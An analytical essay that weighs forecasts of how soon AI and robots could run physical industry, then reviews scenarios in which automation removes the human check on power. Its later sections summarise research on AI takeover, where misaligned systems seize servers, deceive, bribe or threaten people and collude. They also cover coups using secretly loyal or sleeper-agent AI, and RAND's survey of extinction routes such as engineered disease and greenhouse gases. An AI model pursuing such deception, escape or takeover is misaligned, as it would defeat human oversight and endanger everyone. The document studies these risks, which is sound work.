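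The hardest tasks also bear on Cotra's question about brains and bodies. In two of them, the robot's hand was the obstacle. Physical Intelligence could not attempt the dress-shirt task because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve, and its robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. Two of the company's researchers nevertheless believe that intelligence has held robotics back more than hardware has, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. They may be right about most tasks, but they also have a commercial interest in this view because their company supplies the intelligence.

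Other researchers have begun collecting the touch data that Brooks said was missing. *T-Rex* (2026) introduced 100 hours of robot recordings in June. *Spark-0* (2026) followed in October with 1,000 hours of recordings of people working in sensor gloves, and *TacClaw-Infinity* (2026), from the same month, has more than 10,000 hours. The datasets differ too much to show a trend, but touch data is plainly less scarce than when Brooks wrote.

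A common format for touch data is also emerging. Each type of sensor produces its own kind of signal, so recordings from one were of little use to a robot fitted with another. Han, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation*, addressed this by mapping every reading to a position on a standard fingertip. They trained a model on about 5,000 hours of touch data and added its output to four existing robot-control systems. Success rates on 26 real two-armed tasks rose by 14 to 26 percentage points, while feeding in the raw sensor readings gave at most about half that gain. The processing step resembles the one telephone engineers had supplied for speech. Brooks therefore looks right that touch matters but too pessimistic about how long the data would be missing. Figure also seems to have accepted that touch matters, since its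 newer robots use touch sensors and cameras in their palms.

More data won't make robot fingers more durable. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong enough and last long enough for real industrial use, and that the two-fingered gripper of the 1960s is still the dominant robot hand. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, though it might improve markedly. But he hopes that dexterous robot hands will be generally available by 2040, a date he kept when he reviewed his forecasts in mid-2026. His views are strong evidence against Cotra's ten years but weaker support for Lee's fifty.

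### Batteries, wear and repair

Lee worries even more about keeping robots running. He says a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for 10 to 30 years. Some of that advantage may be hard to copy, because a cut finger heals and nobody knows how to manufacture steel and plastic that do the same. Lee compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build an airliner but are nowhere near building a bird that lands on a branch.

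Cotra replied with her second route, the partly biological machines that would let AI skip conventional robots. Lee accepted that enough clever AI would probably find a way, and said he did not want to argue strongly that it never could. But he thought this might require a new kind of technology and decades to develop it.

The evidence on durability differs a lot by type of robot. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoids' batteries lasted minutes rather than hours and that the robots could neither recharge themselves nor get up after a fall. But he also mentions that an Oregon factory retired one of his own company's Sawyer robots, which has an arm but no legs, in late 2025 after 35,236 hours. That is about four years of continuous running, and 35 times as long as Binder's $30,000 robot would need to earn back its price. Robots without legs and complicated fingers can last, so Lee's objection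 applies mainly to machines that would have to go wherever people go.

### From a prototype to hundreds of millions

Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots once somebody has a prototype that can do what a person does. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes predictable once it gets going, but he did not think anyone could predict repairability in the same way.

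Much depends on how many robots are needed. The table gives the time it would take to reach three totals if manufacturers build 10,000 humanoids in the first year, which is about the current output Cotra assumed, and none wear out.

| Yearly growth in production | 1 million robots | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 11 years | 26 years | 33 years |
| Doubling | 7 years | 13 years | 17 years |
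| Tripling | 5 years | 9 years | 11 years |

The 38% is the growth Brooks reports for launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket over eight years, which he considers very high for a complex technology. With doubling every year, as in Cotra's question, it would take 13 to 17 years to reach the numbers Lee has in mind, which is well within his range but too late for her forecast. But Cotra spoke of needing millions of bodies, and at the same pace ten million would take about ten years. Specialised machines would further reduce the number of humanoids needed. On this point, Lee and Cotra disagree more about how many robots an AI population needs than about factories.

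If production takes 20 years at most, then at least 30 of the 50 years in Lee's median forecast must go to developing a good enough robot, or to jobs that robots still can't do. Lee did not break the figure down, but this suggests that a very good, durable robot would shorten his forecast far more than a new robot factory would.

### Delivery robots and driverless cars

Lee's favourite example is Starship, whose delivery robots he went to see at George Mason University six years before the debate. The robots are wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but delivery robots are still not everywhere. Lee couldn't say exactly why, since the hardware needed no breakthrough, but he suspects some combination of reliability, maintenance work and thin profits.

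Delivery robots also need people. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks counts at least three for every delivery: someone to load the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can step in.

Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service, is the better-documented case. Its software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, by Lee's account, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, traces the idea of driverless cars to a talk he attended in 1987 that showed a car driving itself on a German motorway. He first rode in one of Google's cars in 2012. By the summer of 2026, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

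Waymo's cars also still rely on people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights but often sent requests to remote workers to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo then updated the cars to drive more decisively in a power cut. So a technology can still need human help after it appears to work, and engineers can then remove some of that help quite quickly.

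Cotra thinks AI held back self-driving cars more than hardware did, as with humanoid robots. If so, better AI might shorten the wait for future robots. Collier, the moderator, raised a different objection, that delivering lunch by robot earns far less than running a chip plant without staff would. That makes Starship's delivery robots a weak precedent for the chip industry. Waymo is harder to dismiss, because its owner had plenty of money and strong reasons to move quickly.

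More generally, Brooks claims that technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as electricity and container shipping, did so only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly. When a reader suggested that AI might speed things up, Brooks answered that people always believe their own time is different. But the historical record is a limited guide because people had to build and install those earlier technologies, whereas Binder argues that robots would supply that labour. Robots could do so only once they worked well, so the first few million would still have to spread in the ordinary way.

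### The last one per cent of a job

Even a good humanoid robot would have to compete with simpler ones. Lee points out that for most tasks a simpler robot is already cheaper, tougher and easier to repair, and can do 90% of the work. It only needs a person to put the box of parts next to it. A company that wants more output can buy more of these robots and hire a few more people, so it has little reason to pay for a humanoid that can fetch the box itself. People could therefore stay in factories for a long time because they are cheap to keep, even if machines could do their work.

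Brooks also expects specialised machines to win. Schunk, a German company, sells more than 1,000 varieties of two-fingered gripper. Suction cups have become much better at picking items out of jumbled piles, and companies now choose packaging that the cups can hold. The choice of packaging slightly weakens Lee's argument, because it shows firms changing the product so that a simple machine can handle the awkward part of the work.

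Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the work that specialised robots leave to people. She compares this with mental work, where programmers first automated tasks such as arithmetic and chess one at a time, with methods made for each. Then companies trained models on a very broad range of text, which made them able to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. Engineers have so far automated physical work one task at a time too, from the machines of the 1700s to the self-driving car, and Cotra thinks broad training will change that as well. But the text used to train models was already on the internet, whereas someone has to do physical work in order to record it.

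Lee thinks AI could in principle run a whole society by watching workers through cameras and instructing them through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those workers. He hopes nobody would put up with it.

### If every chip worker vanished

Lee's other argument is that factories depend on what their workers know. If everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared overnight, leaving all the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it could quite possibly take the rest of humanity decades to get the chip plants running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan each look after something very specific, and know, for instance, that one machine needs certain settings to avoid a certain problem. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and he thinks the same is true all over the economy.

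The survivors in this story are intelligent and have perfectly good hands. If they would struggle, then AI with excellent robots might struggle too.

Cotra gave two answers. The first is that companies would already have trained AI on the work itself through reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and gets a higher score for doing it better. Her forecast assumes that firms automate the physical work and the software side by side, so machines would have acquired the knowledge before anyone disappeared. The second is that AI might become very good at learning unfamiliar work. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by experiment.

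Some evidence suggests that AI can learn by training on the work, at least for manual skill. Physical Intelligence argues that people can't put such skill into words, any more than a violinist can teach the violin by explaining it, so a robot has to learn from examples of the movement. Its robots learned most of Holson's tasks from a few hours of examples each, but only because the underlying model had already trained on a wide range of other robot data. A comparison model without that training completed none of the tasks. But keeping a chipmaking machine working is a different sort of skill. The important lessons come from rare faults, and an AI can learn them only if the plant's owner records what went wrong and what the engineer did about it.

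Lee suspected that the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise to America might be the real obstacle to building new plants there. If he is right, software that captured this expertise would be very valuable, which strengthens Cotra's case. Lee agreed that people would push to automate this work. Collier pointed out that the incentive to automate is much weaker for the thousands of small suppliers further up the chain. Their know-how may be just as hard to replace.

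For those suppliers, Cotra's argument would have to rely on AIs learning by trial and error. Many copies of an AI could experiment at once and share their results, which human survivors could not do nearly as well. But they would need working equipment and materials, and those might come from other plants that had also stopped. The thought experiment therefore describes a serious problem for an AI that loses its human workers suddenly and early, but the problem is much smaller if people leave the industry gradually, after machines have spent years learning beside them.

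### What would change their minds

Near the end of the debate, Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they expected to see over the next two or three years. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are and what they can do, and above all how much they cost and how easily people can repair them. Fast progress on these would move his forecast earlier. If the number of cheap, reliable humanoids began to climb, even with clumsy hands, he would take that as a sign that he was wrong.

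Cotra would like to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids manufacturers build. She also asks whether $100 million would buy a really good hand today. If it would, the main obstacle is cost, which tends to fall as production grows. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, Lee's longer timetable becomes more plausible.

The survey Cotra wants of the production stack would also show what share of the steps machines do at TSMC and in the power industry. If her forecast is right, that share should rise noticeably within a few years. Lee doubts that this measure would settle much, since he expects specialised robots to take over most steps anyway. He would take rapid progress in robotics with very few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential. If machines took over 95% of the steps in a chip plant and a few people still carried the boxes, both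 Cotra and Lee would think their forecasts were on track.

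## The case that automation would remove the human check on power

Rulers, companies and armies have always needed large numbers of people, who could strike, leak secrets, desert or mutiny. Several researchers argue that machines able to do the same jobs would remove this check on power. Lee hopes nobody would put up with an AI that ran society by giving workers orders through earpieces, but refusing to work would only threaten an AI that needed their labor.

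*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Soldiers have often refused orders to help with a coup, and officials sometimes refuse orders too. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry hurt Nixon badly.

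Governments' need for people may also explain why many of them treat their citizens fairly well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, since autocratic rulers there had to invest in education and the rule of law. On their account, the state's need for people's labour may give them more influence than voting does, but this influence is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without that need.

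Binder's work on automated industry leads him to a similar conclusion, under the heading "Power Without People". Horses worked fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them, and Leontief, the inventor of input-output tables, expected something similar to happen to human workers. A country with few people but an automated industrial base could have far more firepower than a populous country without one. Its government would no longer need its citizens' taxes or military service, so citizens would lose the power they had when the government depended on them.

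The check has never been very strong. Ordinary people have staffed secret police forces and carried out genocides. But a ruler who needs people has to keep enough of them alive and willing to cooperate.

### Oil states as a test

No country can yet do without its people, but some governments depend on them less than others. A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues write that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Binder writes that such rulers can ignore their people and often do, and he thinks full automation could put every government in the same position.

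This comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when a government doesn't depend on taxpayers. Many oil monarchies also spend heavily on their citizens, though perhaps partly because they fear an uprising.

Oil states still need workers and soldiers. Iran's Shah had plenty of oil money in 1978, until oil workers went on strike and cut off much of it. In February 1979, after he had left the country, the army declared itself neutral and his last government fell. If machines had replaced the oil workers and soldiers, neither the strike nor the army's decision could have happened. Full automation could therefore weaken citizens more than oil has.

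People who accept this reasoning disagree about whether power would end up with AI systems that turn against people, a few people whose machines obey them, or nobody in particular.

### Takeover by misaligned AI

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder where Binder works, asks in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) whether AI systems could kill, enslave or confine all of humanity if they tried. He leaves aside why they might try.

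Karnofsky thinks AI systems with roughly human abilities would be dangerous if there were enough of them. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, imagined an AI so much cleverer than people that it could invent overwhelming weapons or manipulate anyone. Using figures from an earlier report by Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could use it to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

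The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. If each needs 10¹⁷ calculations a second, the top of Carlsmith's range for matching a human brain, the same computing power would run only about 300,000 copies. That is closer to the workforce of a large company than to the population of a large country. But Karnofsky expects the AI systems to earn money, which they or their owners could use to rent more computers.

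His scenario unfolds roughly like this:

1. Companies run AI in huge numbers because it is profitable. AI systems help make business decisions and operate cars, robots and perhaps military drones.
2. The systems mostly behave well while they spread. A few cause trouble, but not enough for people to stop using them.
3. Some of them secure property and servers that people can't easily shut down. They might bribe or threaten people into renting the premises, or deceive the company whose computers they already use.
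4. From this base, they make money, build weapons and break into other computer systems.
5. AI systems elsewhere join them, so people can no longer rely on their own servers and robots.

Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which rebels avoid small, doomed attacks until they have a real chance of winning.

Automation matters most in the middle of this sequence. Karnofsky thinks AI systems that already operate many drones could defend some territory fairly easily. If people still operate the weapons, the systems would have to recruit human allies, any of whom might report them.

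The researcher Carl Shulman has discussed similar possibilities with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (Patel, 2023) lists some ways Shulman thinks AI might take over, including seizing infrastructure through cyberattacks, building robot armies and offering technology to countries that cooperate. A government might accept such an offer to gain an advantage over its rivals, and the AI would then have a state's protection without having to fight for it. According to excerpts in *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, in the 2000s he might have put the chance of a forcible takeover at 10%, partly because he expected much more time to prepare.

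Keeping AI rare might not be safe either. Karnofsky, citing Shulman, compares a world with many powerful computers but few AI systems to dry tinder, because a single system that escaped could copy itself widely and face little competition for the hardware.

Cotra describes the most extreme case, a world in which militaries are wholly automated. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that people would by then be worse than useless in any physical contest whose result an outsider could judge, and that AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. This is hard to dispute given her premises, because people would have no armed forces of their own. She also said in her debate with Lee that AI would seem to need self-sufficiency to wipe out humanity, but could take power over people much earlier.

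#### Would AI systems cooperate?

The takeover argument depends on many AI systems having aims opposed to people's and cooperating across companies and countries. It also depends on people missing the warning signs or failing to act on them. Karnofsky expects some warnings, but notes that people in civil wars can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance to win.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AI systems would collude. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he observes that any individual would be almost powerless if the rest of society united against him, but people rarely collude that much except against extreme criminals. He thinks AI systems in China and America are already unlikely to collude with each other, and he expects ownership of AI to be fairly decentralised. He therefore considers lasting checks and balances much more likely.

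Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between companies or governments won't help if their AI systems have more in common with each other than with people. He is right about what would follow in that case, but this doesn't show that the case will arise. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than the rich people in Cowen's comparison, since they could share the same aims, but systems that different countries trained for different purposes might not.

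Cowen's lone individual is also protected because others usually gain more by hiring him or trading with him than by ganging up on him. If automation meant that machines could do all his work more cheaply, that protection would be weaker, even if the machines still competed with each other.

### A gradual handover

Cowen was replying to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people could lose control even if AI systems don't collude. They think this could happen through many separate decisions to use AI, each of which seems sensible to the company or government making it.

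#### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described an early version of this idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). His scenario starts with software that helps managers run companies. It soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies can negotiate with each other very quickly, so they increasingly trade among themselves. Eventually a group of them, which Critch calls the production web, can supply its own materials, power, buildings and robots.

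For a while, people do well, because those who lose their jobs receive generous retirement packages and goods are very cheap. Governments struggle to follow what the companies are doing, especially after the companies stop using human-run banks. The companies are also hard to sue, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers and prices are low. Even the companies' boards become unsure whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities, which are too well defended to shut down. Production then gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

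Critch retells the story with some details changed. For instance, engineers lose their work before managers do, or banks automate and keep up with the trading. In one version, governments demand regular reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and the others have to follow or decline. People ask for a shutdown, but their governments would have to fight a civil war to carry it out.

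Critch explains why the ending stays the same by describing friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up. Similarly, changing one company's behaviour might achieve very little while competition keeps pushing the rest. He therefore wants researchers to look for ways to reduce that pressure and help companies cooperate, as well as ways to improve each AI system.

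The stories make the process easy to imagine, but three versions by one author can't show that real economies would have the same outcome. The stories also involve more misalignment than Critch's emphasis on competition suggests. Training that rewarded productive business practices gave the companies real objectives that are opaque, and nobody chose oxygen depletion as a goal.

A company whose AI obeyed its shareholders might still do this if its board, worried about faster rivals, told the AI to stop checking with it before each decision. The AI would be following instructions, but the board would know less and less about what it was doing. Every board might prefer that all the companies slow down but be unable to arrange it. Competition explains a loss of oversight quite well, but it is less clear why shareholders would keep accepting the arrangement once they were running out of food.

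#### When states and markets stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that companies mostly produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most of that money comes from work. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and roughly 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work, people would need another source of income, and companies would have less reason to produce what they want.

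A similar change could happen in government. A state that taxed AI profits would have less reason to invest in its citizens' skills. It could replace police officers and soldiers who might refuse orders, and use surveillance to stop protests before they grew. AI might also draft and interpret the laws, which could become too complicated for people to use without an AI's help. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the state did.

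In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have little say over the future. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people's position was secure.

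People would probably notice many of these changes, but Kulveit and colleagues think it would be hard to respond. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens could buy food again, but the political problem would get worse because they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

#### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind Forethought's growth estimates, is not persuaded that this would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, Davidson (2025) argues that income would go to the owners of capital, who are people and could have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, he adds, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was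 left.

Davidson also points out that a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. If their AI advisers were truthful, these people would know they were about to lose power, and he thinks they could probably agree to prevent it. Ordinary citizens might lose their influence, but the result would be extreme inequality rather than the end of human control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

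Property may be too unreliable to support this argument. Ownership depends on courts and police, so people living on dividends would rely on the state to respect their claims. If they lost their shares, they couldn't earn more money as workers can now, because their labour would be worthless. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics tend to rely on one part of society to solve the problem in another. States can regulate companies, and culture can influence states, but all three would come to need people less at the same time.

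A ruler's formal authority can also fade while the title remains. British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. This is a poor example of a peaceful handover, though, because Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, had him executed and later helped to overthrow James II.

Davidson himself offers a stronger version of the gradual argument. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models for customers. Many customers choose AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. Those who insist on truthful AI build fewer companies and slowly lose their share of the economy. He found this version more convincing than he had expected. But it requires AI that doesn't seek power and yet isn't fully honest, and he doubts that this combination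 would last. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment for years at more than 100 times human speed, so they might well fix the problem unless they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

Some of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. An AI that does exactly what a company wants is aligned with the company, even if the company's success leaves most people without influence. Competition between such companies could plausibly disempower most citizens by itself. For the owners and political leaders to lose power as well, something else would have to go wrong. For example, the AI might be subtly dishonest, or the owners and leaders might fail to agree even when their own survival was at stake.

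#### Would people resist?

Another objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The feedback loops in these scenarios always make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce movements that push the other way. People also react to what they expect, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail, even if its finances were sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before the AI arrives.

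This is a fair criticism, although Critch's stories do include people demanding a shutdown, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why resistance might fail. The timing of resistance seems more important. Strikes can do the most damage before machines can replace the workers, so resistance would have a much better chance early than late. But it could also give a frightened government a reason to automate its police and army sooner.

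### A coup with loyal machines

A small group might seize power rather than gain it through competition. Davidson and colleagues consider how the leaders of an AI company, a head of state or military officials could use AI to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. They assume that AI has become better than top human experts at skills such as developing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that it can control robots able to replace soldiers. Today's systems are far short of this, but the argument does not require AI to rebel or a single company to dominate the industry. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier.

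#### Singular loyalty

Singular loyalty means an AI workforce openly answers to one person or a small group. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country that buys robot soldiers during a tense standoff with a rival. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody clearly settles which takes priority because they are under pressure to deploy quickly. When he later gives an illegal order that helps him seize power, some robots obey.

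This could happen without the developers intending it. Leaders have legitimate authority, and an army that questioned every order would be useless. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what the law requires. An AI might also know less about recent events than a human soldier would, so a plotter could give it false information. Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make military AI obey the law, but they expect that pressure to be weaker in an emergency.

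#### Secret loyalty

A secretly loyal AI appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the head of a leading AI company that has replaced its researchers with AI.

1. The chief executive tells the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him.
2. Those systems help design later generations and pass on the loyalty.
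3. The government and the army buy the later systems, which pass their safety tests.
4. Once enough of them control weapons, they carry out the coup.

Today, installing a sophisticated secret loyalty in an AI system would take a lot of technical work, and some of the researchers involved would probably notice or object. If AI did that work, a chief executive might need no human accomplices.

Researchers have trained AI models called "sleeper agents" to conceal their real goals until they have a chance to act on them. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of deception is still basic and easy to discover. Detection methods should also improve. But outside inspectors might have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, or lack access to its training data.

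#### Exclusive access

The third danger is that only a few people can use the most powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough computing power for 10²³ calculations a second. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, that would be enough to run between one million and ten billion copies of it, depending on where the brain's computing power falls within Carlsmith's range of estimates. A small group could use these copies to develop weapons without employees who might alert the public, or to take control of robots that the army already owned. It could also use them to help with propaganda and find weaknesses in the constitution.

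A group trying to seize power might not need much of the army. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units could not intervene. Machines could therefore make a coup possible long before they can supply an entire army or keep a Chilean mine running.

Holding power after a coup could be harder than seizing it. Davidson and colleagues expect AI workers to make strikes ineffective and to let a ruler discard even his closest allies, but this would require far more automation than the coup itself. If people still ran the power stations and ports, they could strike, as Iran's oil workers did. Waiting until machines could do those jobs too would make a dictator more secure, but it would also give opponents time to stop him.

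Davidson and colleagues believe countermeasures could make the risk very low. They want AI developers to train systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and to check them for secret loyalties. They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no one person controls enough military AI to stage a coup. A powerful leader could remove some of these safeguards, but doing so openly might alert others in time.

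### Why authoritarian states might gain most

A ruler who fears his own army has a reason to replace it with machines. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue that autonomous weapons would let authoritarian governments rely on fewer soldiers, who might one day turn on them, and give them tighter central control over the rest. Russia and China also have shrinking working-age populations, so machines would help them maintain the size of their forces.

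Kulveit and colleagues see a similar attraction in civilian government, where AI officials that stayed under control would not take bribes, build up their own following or challenge the leadership on principle. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might also have an advantage in an industrial explosion. Such a state might overtake its rivals in industry even if it reached human-level AI later.

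This is a plausible account of motives, but it is not yet evidence of what these governments will do. Hill and Gerras use it to argue that the United States must develop such weapons itself, and they offer no case of a regime replacing unreliable troops with machines. A suspicious ruler might distrust the machines too, because the engineers who trained and updated them could make them secretly loyal to someone else.

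Automation might weaken this check more in democracies than in dictatorships. A dictator has already weakened many of the institutions that could stop him. An elected leader who attempts a coup has to find many people willing to break the law, but would not need them if machines carried out the orders.

### What better alignment would prevent

The three routes need different things from AI, so a safeguard against one may not help with the others.

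| | AI takeover | Gradual handover | Coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI must be like | Misaligned, and able to cooperate against people | Cheaper or more effective than people | Obedient to a small group |
| What drives the process | The AI systems' own aims | Competition between companies and countries | A few people's desire for power |
| Who ends up in control | AI systems | A small elite, or perhaps nobody | The plotters |
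| How much automation it needs | Enough AI-run machines to overpower people | Most of the economy and government | Possibly only part of the army |

If alignment means making AI do what its operators intend, better alignment would block a takeover by AI but not a coup by people using it. It could even make a coup more tempting, because few plotters would trust their lives to obviously unreliable machines. Davidson and colleagues note that if the machines' misalignment were well hidden, the plotters might succeed and then lose power to them. Better alignment would also make a gradual handover less dangerous, particularly if AI gave people honest advice, but companies could still compete to replace workers with perfectly obedient AI.

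Preventing a coup depends on whom the AI obeys and which orders it refuses. An army of machines that reliably rejected illegal orders might protect a democracy better than human soldiers, who can be frightened or bribed. But such machines would need some judgement of their own about what was legal. If that judgement were badly wrong, they might refuse a legitimate order to stand down, which is how an AI takeover could begin.

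A similar conflict arises over who should have access to AI. Sharing it among many companies and institutions makes a coup harder, but it may increase the competition that Critch wants to reduce. Putting development into a single project would ease that competition but give the project's leaders far more power. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI development unless other dangers make it necessary.

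## The case that people would stay in control

People who doubt that automation would end human control mostly rely on one of two arguments. One is that AI needs people to keep it running, so an AI that killed them would destroy itself. The other is that people decide how to build and use AI, and can keep choosing arrangements that leave them in charge. The first would apply even to a hostile AI that had escaped every safeguard, while the second is about preventing that situation.

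### An AI that killed everyone would soon stop working

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that both sides can lose a conflict, and that if everyone did drop dead tomorrow, the AI would probably fail too.

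Data centres need the electricity grid, and people run its power stations and make its spare parts. The chips also wear out after about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, whose know-how others have found hard to copy.

A very capable AI might work all this out for itself, but it could not be confident that it would succeed without trying. If it killed everyone first, it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Good robot hands would not give it those skills, for the same reason that Lee's survivors would struggle to restart the chip plants.

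The AI could practise running its own industry first, but AI Impacts thinks people would be much more likely to notice this. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its aims, but it should be easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors and maintaining its own power grid.

This argument assumes that the AI cares about its future. An AI without long-term goals would not mind destroying itself, but it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. AI Impacts accepts that some danger remains, since people sometimes kill others and then themselves. An overconfident AI would also be dangerous, because it might wrongly believe that it could manage without people.

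One reader complained in a comment that the argument misses obvious partial solutions because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side. For example, an AI that ran a tenth of its chips at a time and kept the rest as spares might make them last 50 years or more, if chips keep well in storage. It would still need electricity and some robots to swap the chips, but far less of both than today's data centres need. It would then have decades to learn how to make new chips.

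A bigger problem with the claim that people would notice is that they might see nothing wrong. If companies and countries race to automate production, as Cotra and Binder expect, the AI would not need to practise in secret, because its owners would pay for the practice and present it to shareholders as progress.

Planned Obsolescence also predicts a period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether those people are replaceable. A cautious AI would presumably be unsure too, which might protect people for a little longer. But that protection would eventually end, much sooner on Cotra's forecast than on Lee's.

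### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, and his team examined whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. RAND published their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025, and Vermeer described the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They ignored whether AI would want to kill people, and they counted only the death of every human as a success for the AI, not the collapse of civilisation.

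They examined three ways an AI might go about it:

- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. There are too few to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- **Engineered diseases** could plausibly cause extinction, but it would be difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases could probably be close to 100% lethal, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
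- **Climate change** from carbon dioxide would leave some places habitable, such as the poles. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people produce each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The last two results damage the original hypothesis, though Vermeer stresses that each plan would be immensely hard to carry out and that none could happen by accident. His team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met four requirements:

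1. It would need to have extinction as an objective.
2. It would need control of the relevant physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would need to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would need to keep working without people, because some would survive the collapse of society and the AI would have to finish the job.

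The fourth requirement resembles the AI Impacts argument, but it is easier for the AI to meet. Vermeer's AI only has to outlast the last survivors, so it does not have to be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. Chips that work for several years might be enough. In the greenhouse gas case, the AI might not have to last even that long, since the gases would go on heating the planet after it broke down.

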